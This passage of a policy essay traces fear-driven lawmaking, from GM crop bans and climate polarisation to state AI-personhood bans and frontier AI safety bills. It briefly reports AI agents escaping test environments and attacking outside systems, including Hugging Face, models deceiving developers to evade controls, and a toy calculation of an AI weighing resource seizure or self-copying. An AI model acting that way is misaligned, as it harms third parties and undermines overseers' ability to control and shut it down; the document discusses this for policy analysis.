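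Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the British press campaigned against genetically modified crops, and supermarkets began removing them from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new ones from October 1998 until May 2004. In 2003 it required labels on food in which modified material made up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing scientific evidence of danger, and 19 of the 28 members at the time did so for all or part of their territory.

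Under the resulting policy, European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops, but they import millions of tons of modified soy each year to feed their animals, and shops don't have to label the meat, milk or eggs. If the crops were dangerous to animals, the policy would leave most of that danger in place. Shoppers who want to avoid supporting the technology can rely on labels for only part of their diet. The ban on growing is therefore partly symbolic, though it has real costs for farmers and plant breeders.

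Some of the people harmed lived outside Europe. In 2002, Zambia refused genetically modified maize sent as food aid during a severe food shortage. Its government cited health worries and also feared that modified grain would get into the country's fields and hurt its exports to Europe.

### Climate change in the United States

The fear of climate change was well supported, but political parties moved further apart on the issue as experts grew more certain that people were causing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, called it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and by 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

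In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Both parties had the same scientific evidence, so the evidence alone can't explain why their views moved in different directions.

The timing suggests that politicians divided before the public did. Shipan and Lowry, in *Environmental Policy and Party Divergence in Congress* (2001), found that the parties' votes on environmental bills had been moving apart since the 1970s. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014) found that the gap between the parties' supporters on environmental spending widened mainly after the early 1990s. These studies cover environmental policy in general, so they are only indirect evidence about climate change.

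*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a measure of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, and compared it with the weather, scientific reports, news coverage, the economy and what politicians were doing. Politicians' actions and the economy had the strongest effects on concern, while scientific information had little effect.

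It is less clear which elites mattered. One familiar explanation is that Republican voters followed skeptical Republican leaders, some of whom had help from the oil industry. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Democratic politicians were more prominent in climate coverage than Republican skeptics for much of the period, and concluded that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats. If so, an alarm can divide the public before anyone on the other side denies it. Timing alone doesn't prove either explanation, because politicians also adjust what they say to the polls.

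The debate over climate change produced little federal law. In 1997, before voters had divided on the issue, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In 2009 the House voted 219–212 to cap emissions with tradable permits, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats finally passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of them in 2025. Neither bill received any votes from the other party.

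The subsidies addressed the real hazard, which the Comics Code mostly failed to do, but many of them lasted about three years, while the Code lasted 57.

### When fear led to good rules

These cases offer little evidence that more accurate fears led to better laws. The table compares some features that seem to have mattered more.

| Case | How well evidence supported the fear | Did experts have a proposal ready? | Who could change or block the rule |
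|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | Poorly | No, most wanted more research | The publishers |
| Recombinant DNA | Poorly for ordinary experiments | Yes, from Asilomar | The NIH, after public notice |
| Nuclear power | Well for meltdowns, poorly for the radiation dose | Yes, within seven months | The NRC, but local governments could obstruct a plant |
| Modified crops | Poorly for health, better for some farming problems | Yes, case-by-case assessment | National governments |
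| Climate change | Well | Yes, a cap with tradable permits | Whichever party controlled Congress |

A concrete proposal helped when fear was high, but it was not much use once one party had decided to oppose it. The Asilomar scientists had a graded plan that the NIH could turn into rules, and the Kemeny commission traced the Three Mile Island accident to faults that someone could fix. The senators who investigated comics had only a feeling that they were nasty, so the publishers wrote a code that banned almost anything a critic might dislike. Climate experts did have a concrete proposal, tradable permits, which Congress had already used against acid rain. Both presidential candidates supported such permits for carbon in 2008, but one party then decided to oppose them.

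Technology scares did the most harm where a government could block a technology without bearing the consequences. Suffolk County could block the Shoreham nuclear plant without paying for it from its own budget, although residents later paid through their electricity bills. European governments could please worried voters by banning genetically modified crops that few of their farmers grew. A frontier AI law could create the same problem if it let many separate bodies stop a model without requiring any of them to explain why.

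The recombinant DNA guidelines are the most attractive model for AI, because they began strict and loosened as evidence came in. But the NIH was regulating a technique whose basic risks stayed much the same while scientists learned about them. AI models keep changing, so similar rules would need to be as easy to tighten as to loosen. Most of the early biologists also depended on one public funder, whereas frontier AI companies raise their own money, so an agency couldn't enforce guidelines on them by threatening to withhold grants.

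### The limits of the comparison

The five cases can show that an outcome is possible and suggest what to look for in a new case. They were chosen because they ended differently, so they can't show how often fear produces good law.

Hindsight also makes it too easy to judge these scares. The scientists at Asilomar didn't know that recombinant DNA would cause no epidemic, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. The senators could defend their attack on comics the same way, but their defense would be weaker. The biologists could describe how a microbe might spread, and they had a way to revise their precautions as they learned more. The senators asked for research on comics, but the Code didn't depend on the results.

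Warnings that lead people to prevent a disaster can also look like false alarms. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and governments restricted the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which governments had done nothing. In their simulation, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Someone who saw only that the disaster didn't happen might count the warnings as another panic. For most scares, nobody has a model good enough to simulate what would have happened without the policy. We can't say how many reactor accidents better training prevented after 1979, and it would be just as hard to count the AI disasters that a safety law had prevented.

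None of the five technologies could carry out a plan of its own, and neither could the books and films in Grady and Castro's history. These cases are therefore better evidence of how legislators behave when people are frightened than of how dangerous AI is.

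## State laws that deny AI sentience or personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills to stop AI from becoming a legal person or to declare that it has no consciousness. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a survey of these bills, reports that four states have passed such a bill. No American court had recognized an AI as a person before any of the four laws, so the legislators acted preemptively. A law to prevent an AI catastrophe would require the same willingness to act early, so it is worth asking what persuaded legislators here.

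### From orangutans to chatbots

The first ban was mainly about animals and nature. In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, introduced HB 647, which denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Humans are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so the bill could have removed legal personhood from nearly everyone and everything that had it in Idaho. Within about a week Nichols replaced it with HB 720, which restricted the animal category to "nonhuman" animals and did not affect the personhood of companies and cities. The governor signed it that March.

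Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reconstructed the debate from recordings of the hearings. Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it worried about legal rights for farm animals. She knew of no campaign for nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". As evidence of the danger elsewhere, she offered three stories:

- A tree in Georgia had become the legal owner of a house. In fact no court has ever ruled on the tree's status, and even the local legend gives it only the land within eight feet of its trunk.
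- An orangutan had brought its personhood from Argentina to Florida. An Argentine appeals court had already overturned the ruling that made it a person.
- A planned brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. There is no sign that anyone had suggested this, and Houston had banned the brothel.

Liebman calls this a moral panic. False horror stories are one of the better signs of a moral panic, but a moral panic also requires widespread concern, and nothing in the hearings suggests that many people in Idaho were worried about orangutans or robots. The episode looks more like an industry request that included some lurid examples.

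North Dakota's bill the following year arose from a fear that digital systems would replace human government. Its sponsor, Republican Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures" and take away the courts' authority. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) grouped his bill with two others from that year. Discredited claims of fraud in the 2020 election led Arizona legislators to pass a ban on AI in elections, which the governor vetoed. A Rhode Island bill would have outlawed inhalable chips that could be used to control people.

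Christensen denied encouraging conspiracy theories and said he wanted to assert the superiority of humans over digital systems. His original North Dakota bill would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". Liebman therefore doesn't count the law as a true personhood ban, though most other lists include it.

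Utah's 2024 law was also mostly about nature. Its Republican sponsor, Walt Brooks, laughed at the idea when a constituent suggested it, until he read that environmentalists were using personhood to protect rivers. Campaigners for the Great Salt Lake spoke against the bill, and one witness cited a poll in which 60% of Utahns supported protecting the lake by giving it rights. Under the law, a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of things, including AI, plants and the weather.

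### Bills about AI alone

Since 2025, most of the new bills have focused on AI, and several also declare that it is not sentient.

| State and bill | Introduced | Declares AI non-sentient? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | 2022 | No | Law |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | 2023 | No | Law, as a definition of "person" |
| Utah HB 249 | 2024 | No | Law |
| Tennessee SB 837 | 2025 | No | Law since April 2026 |
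| Missouri HB 1462, HB 1746 and HB 1769 | 2025–2026 | Yes | Not passed |
| Ohio HB 469 | 2025 | Yes | Still in committee in spring 2026; lapses at the end of the year unless passed |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | 2026 | Yes | Failed |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | 2026 | Accounts differ | Passed the House, died in the Senate |

None of the four laws declares AI non-sentient, and the bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would do so have failed or stalled. Tennessee came closest, with a bill that, as introduced, defined "life" to exclude machines. The final version only excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's statutes, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

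Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94–2 in March 2026. PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows that a Senate committee approved it in April but lists no vote by the full Senate. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that many bills got stuck in the Senate that year and that he would look for ways to bring some of his ideas back. Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but Maynard didn't think his bill would have conflicted with the order, since it didn't regulate how businesses use AI.

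The Ohio bill is the most ambitious. It calls AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would also void any marriage to an AI and stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. The marriage clause got the bill mocked on Stephen Colbert's late-night show.

### What a ban changes

These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no legal rights or duties to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that they mainly constrain judges. American courts can develop the law case by case, so without these laws a judge might one day have recognized an AI as a person even if no statute did. A later legislature can still repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged Utah's law, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law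 was constitutional.

The laws' effect on a limited legal status for AI is less clear. Liebman describes two theories of personhood. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a collection of many rights and duties, and something can have a few of them without being a person. Suppose a state wanted an AI agent to hold a fund for compensating anyone the agent injured. A ban on AI personhood would forbid this under the orthodox theory, because holding the fund would make the agent a person, but might allow it under the bundle theory. Utah defines personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or another legal person, but doesn't specify whether one right is enough.

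Ohio's bill would also make the "owner or user" of an AI system responsible for any harm it causes, while a developer would be liable only for negligence or a defect. But the bill defines "owner" to include any company that creates or operates an AI system, so OpenAI would be both the owner and the developer of ChatGPT. A court would have to decide which rule applied.

### What the sponsors want

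The sponsors' main reasons are religion, legal responsibility and the safety of children. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, relies on *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as saying, "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak," because the donkey still isn't human. Mark Pody, a sponsor of Tennessee's law, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", according to *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026).

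Claggett's example is a reason to deny AI the legal status of a human being, as other states have done. But it undermines the part of his bill that calls AI non-sentient, which those states haven't passed, because a donkey can feel pain even though it isn't human.

The argument about responsibility is more practical. Maynard wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). A proposed Kentucky bill is meant to stop people from avoiding criminal responsibility on the grounds that they used AI to commit the crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

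The argument about children is the weakest. The Tennessee sponsors cited teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that a child's attachment to a chatbot probably doesn't depend on the chatbot's legal status. Rules on how chatbots may talk to minors would deal with the problem more directly, and several states passed such rules in 2026.

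It is hard to show that the sponsors gained much. The Idaho bill served farm businesses, and Claggett got national publicity, though much of it was ridicule. The technology industry does not seem to be behind the bills either. TechNet, whose members include leading AI companies, opposed Ohio's bill because of its liability rules.

Legislators copied from one another. Missouri's bills share their main clauses with Ohio's, including a ban on considering AI to have consciousness or "similar traits of living beings". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat Utah's list of eleven categories. The Washington bill was a response to a city's vote to give a river legal rights. Copying is normal in American lawmaking, but a legislator who copies a list that groups AI with the weather probably hasn't thought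 much about AI. Few experts on AI or consciousness had input, and almost nobody organized against the bills.

### Is this becoming a party position?

The parties divided at first. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the Idaho and Utah bills and 5 against, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. These totals can't be quite right, because they imply 165 votes in favor and 39 against, and the four floor votes add up to 157 in favor and 39 against. The difference is too small to change the conclusion that the parties divided.

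Democrats and Republicans were much less divided over bills that dealt only with AI. The Tennessee House voted 93–2. Republicans hold 75 of its 99 seats, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted yes. The same reasoning suggests that at least a dozen Democrats voted for Oklahoma's bill, which also had a Democratic co-author. The Tennessee Senate, which has six Democrats, was more divided, voting 26–6.

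Some on the left also oppose AI personhood. The Kentucky bill comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich already use corporate personhood to escape accountability and that technology investors now want to use robot personhood the same way.

This fits the finding by Jacobson and colleagues that AI bills divide the parties when they involve an existing partisan dispute. Idaho's and Utah's bills involved the dispute over the environment, so those votes may be weak evidence of what either party thinks of AI. A few votes from different states and years can't prove this pattern, though.

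The agreement may not last. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (Caviola, 2026) predicts deep disagreement over whether AI systems are conscious and deserve rights. Consciousness is hard to define and measure, and people have conflicting economic, political and emotional reasons to believe in it or deny it. AI systems also behave in human-like ways but work very differently inside, so people with opposing views can each find support in the same system. Caviola warns that the disagreement could polarize politics and make regulation unstable. In surveys so far, most people are unsure or skeptical, which leaves party leaders plenty of room to shape opinion.

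In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) are more hopeful. They think public deliberation could produce an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma may be an early example. A Christian conservative can oppose AI personhood because of *imago dei*, and a socialist can oppose it because it might protect rich companies, even if they disagree about consciousness.

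Declaring AI non-sentient undermines this arrangement, because supporters must also endorse a claim about consciousness. The consensus would be even harder to maintain if someone proposed protecting AI systems from cruelty without making them persons, as the law does for animals. A person who opposed AI personhood only to keep companies accountable could accept such a bill, but someone who believes machines can never feel anything would probably find it absurd. AI consciousness would become a partisan issue if most Republicans took one of these positions and most Democrats took the other.

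### The case for a ban

The argument about accountability is strongest when it concerns who would pay for the damage an AI does. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, compares an AI person to a company. A company's owners are usually not liable for its debts, and courts rarely make exceptions. Personhood could protect an AI's developer in the same way. Suppose a developer gave an AI $1 million of its own and the AI then did $50 million of damage. The victims could take the $1 million but might have no claim on the developer for the rest. Some scholars would require the AI to carry insurance, but nobody yet knows how much would be enough.

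Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern in October 2026. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

The other main argument, which Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make in *The Rights Monster*, is that almost any rights for AI would lead step by step to humans losing control of the world. Hoel is the neuroscientist who once wrote that "panic is necessary", and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute. An AI that could own property and sign contracts could build up wealth legally. AI systems could also be copied, so if they could vote, a company that made ten million copies of one would control more votes than most American states have.

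Hoel and Aguirre accept that artificial consciousness may be possible. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that a swarm of copies wouldn't have the lasting individual self that human rights protect. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel says it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because AI runs on silicon. Claggett, by contrast, holds that AI is "forever and always" non-sentient. Hoel and Aguirre's paper therefore supports the Ohio bill's clauses on property and companies, but not its declaration about sentience.

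### The case against a broad ban

A statute can't settle whether a machine feels pain the way it can settle who may own a house. The Regulatory Review points out that legislatures do write scientific judgments into law, as in legal definitions of death, but that those judgments rest on broad agreement, which doesn't exist for AI consciousness. If a legislature declares AI non-sentient and is wrong, the law provides no way to detect the mistake.

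The Regulatory Review warns that the AI bills could discourage research, and compares them to a 1996 law that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. That law didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is rather weak, as The Regulatory Review partly admits, because the gun law threatened one agency's budget, while the AI bills don't restrict research funding.

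Its proposed remedy is sensible whether or not that fear is justified. A ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a report from a scientific body could trigger a review. None of the laws has such a clause. A simple majority can repeal them, so critics exaggerate a little when they say the laws close the question permanently. But few politicians would want to campaign on having voted to allow AI personhood, so a ban could easily stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

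A ban also doesn't solve the accountability problem by itself. If an AI agent causes damage that nobody intended or could have foreseen, the victims may be unable to show that any human was negligent. The agent can't pay, because it isn't a legal person, and its developer may not have to. AI Frontiers therefore argues for keeping open the option of limited legal status, so that a court could fine an agent or cut off its access to computing power. An agent wouldn't need to be conscious to respond to such penalties, just as companies respond to fines without being conscious.

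States can hold people responsible more simply, without addressing personhood. Kalantry describes a California law that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, which removes the excuse that worries Maynard. A victim might still have to prove that somebody was at fault, but a legislature could go further and make developers pay for some kinds of damage regardless of fault.

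### Would a ban make a catastrophe less likely?

Most sponsors of these laws have not presented them as protection against catastrophe. But scholars disagree about whether AI rights would make an AI takeover more or less likely, so denying those rights could affect that risk in the long run.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect companies to build AI systems that pursue their own goals and come into conflict with humans, and they argue that existing law increases this danger. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 44), Salib argues that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would reduce the risk that they attack humanity.

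A simplified example shows how this could work. Imagine an AI agent that wants resources and could earn 10 units by honest work:

1. If the law lets anyone take its earnings, honest work is worth nothing to the agent. A 5% chance of seizing 100 units is worth 5 on average, so it does better by attempting the seizure.
2. If the law protects its earnings, honest work is worth 10 and the seizure is still worth 5, so it does better by working.
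3. If owning property also makes the agent more powerful and raises its chance of success to 15%, the seizure is worth 15, and it again does better by attempting it.

Salib and Goldstein have the second case in mind, and Hoel and Aguirre worry about something like the third. Nobody has measured how much property would add to an AI's power, or whether a real system would weigh its options this neatly. AI Frontiers suggests trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale, which could provide some evidence, though an agent that behaved well with $1,000 might behave differently with $1 billion.

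Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several other prominent figures worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off an AI, even a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could require an off-switch even for an AI with the full rights of a natural person. Shutting a system down reversibly and storing it would interfere much less with its right to exist than deleting it, and the law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety. But no court has applied these principles to an AI. A developer that feared a lawsuit might hesitate before shutting a system down, and even a short delay could give a dangerous system time to copy itself elsewhere.

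The four existing laws stop an AI from being a legal person, but AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether AI agents can run a company, which is already a legal person. This gap may be where the risk of AI gaining power is greatest. Such a company could own property, sign contracts and sue on the agents' behalf. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that a single AI agent could run entirely. Since American states generally let companies from other states do business, an AI-run Delaware company could probably operate in Idaho despite Idaho's ban on AI personhood.

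Ohio's bill would at least stop an AI from managing a company. It would also require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect public safety, and developers to "prioritize safety mechanisms". Calling a system "aligned", meaning that its aims match what people want, would not excuse anyone from liability. But the bill doesn't specify what supervision involves or name an agency to check it.

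Its reporting rule is equally vague. Companies would have to notify "the relevant authorities" after an incident that caused death, serious injury or major property damage. OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this rule, because it isn't obvious that hacking a company's computers counts as property damage. The rule also wouldn't cover near misses, which could give the earliest warning of a catastrophe.

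The enacted bans have probably not changed catastrophic risk much so far, because they regulate no developer and require no testing. For now they are close to symbolic, though they could have real effects if a court is ever asked to recognize an AI as a person. Personhood bills have also used up some legislative time. Maynard can file only eight bills a year, and he used one on AI personhood. Of his other two AI bills that year, one would have required human oversight of AI in state agencies and the other would have protected children from harmful chatbots. Both dealt with systems that people already use, and both died in the Senate, as the personhood bill did.

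## Bills on catastrophic AI risk

The personhood laws put no duties on the companies that build frontier models. The first American bill that seriously tried to impose such duties was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It relied on the contested belief that a future model could help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple a power grid. No model had yet helped anyone do either when the legislature passed the bill that August.

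### SB 1047 and the claims about it

In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant disasters such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage.

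Some of the opposition relied on false claims. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their model. An early draft did make developers certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying on purpose, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. In a poll that found only 28% in favor, the California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, but the bill was aimed at companies that spend $100 million training one model.

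Other complaints were fair when critics first made them. The original bill also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which could have applied to small companies as training got cheaper. It was unclear how the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, could shut down other people's copies. Wiener later amended the bill to add the cost threshold and exempt copies outside the developer's control.

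Supporters could be misleading too. Wiener often said that the bill required only the testing that companies had already promised to do, but it would also have let the attorney general sue them, which those promises did not. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in which 77% of Californians favored requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, but that question measured support for testing in general. Neither poll shows much about what Californians thought of SB 1047, which most of them had probably never heard of.

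In August Wiener dropped the perjury clause and a proposed new regulator, and mostly limited the attorney general to suing when harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Support still narrowed, from 32–1 in the state senate's first vote in May to 30–9 in its vote on the final text. Opinion on the bill did not divide neatly by party. Several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it.

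Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. The law he signed a year later covered fewer companies and required less of them, which suggests that this objection wasn't his main reason for the veto.

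### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener built SB 53 around that idea. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

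| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
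| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

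For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. A court could also have considered whether the company's precautions were good enough, whereas under SB 53 it mostly considers whether the company followed its own published plan. A company with a vague plan therefore has less to fear than one with a strict plan.

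SB 53 is still useful because it penalizes companies for abandoning their safety frameworks. Before the law, several leading companies published frameworks voluntarily but could abandon them whenever a competitor got ahead. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

Its reporting rule is narrower than it sounds, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe already under way. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models hurt nobody. It would probably qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, and only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length.

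The RAISE Act is the best example so far of a strong bill passing without much public attention. The version the legislature passed barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state senate approved it 58–1. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted yes. Technology companies then lobbied Governor Hochul, and the ban on risky releases and most of the fines were removed. Culpepper would expect this outcome when few voters are watching. Bipartisan support got the bill through the legislature but didn't protect its strongest clause in the governor's negotiations.

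### The fight over preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause got so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards she hadn't known about it.

Then governors, state attorneys general, children's advocates and musicians began to object. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects singers from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with its main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, but then changed her mind. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

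Senators felt less strongly than the count suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the clause, and even Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The objections were mostly about children, artists and states' rights, and very little about catastrophe. But the moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Concern about present harms therefore probably protected a law on catastrophic risk, although Luccioni and LaCroix worry that talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

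Supporters of preemption failed again that December, when they tried to add it to the annual defense bill, so President Donald Trump acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows what happened next:

- On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
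- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicted with federal regulation.

None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, so the threat didn't stop New York. But in May 2026, Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a milder one based on notices. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled yet. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado's legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for two years.

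The main preemption bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, for three years, stop states from adding new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. When the sponsors released a draft, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

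In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let more protective state laws stand. If the federal law gave companies seven days to report an incident, it would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast points out, and that is harder when one has a shorter deadline and the other has a larger fine.

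By December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws on frontier AI. Democrats take over the House in January and are more likely to want Trahan's version, but Trump would still have to sign it.

### Testing, liability and the stalled talks

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced their own safety bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Anyone developing a model above a set level of computing power would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). PolicyRisk notes that releasing a model for anyone to download would count as deploying it.

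The U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for a developer who deploys a model without taking part in the program. The minimum fine would be only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue, which came to about $178 million a day in August 2026. More importantly, the ban on deployment applies to companies that refuse to join, so a company that joined, cooperated and got alarming results could apparently still release its model.

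The bill made no progress for a year. Then AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and broke into outside systems, and in September 2026 current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could end humanity. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill, which they had written long before the agents' attacks, and argued that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

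Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also brought out legislation to give powerful models a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut them down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A kill switch is easy to explain to voters and would be worth having, but it is useful only once somebody knows there is a problem. In the July incident, OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing.

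The bill with the most powerful sponsors was a draft that Cruz was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and overridden state laws. A company could have challenged a block in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

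On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for acting before the midterms "essentially shut". By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both admitted that their talks were at a standstill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

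Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several obstacles to federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fear of extinction was overstated and that companies "can self-regulate". Trump opposed new restrictions. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Several Senate Republicans said their policy lunch that week didn't cover AI regulation in any depth. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess.

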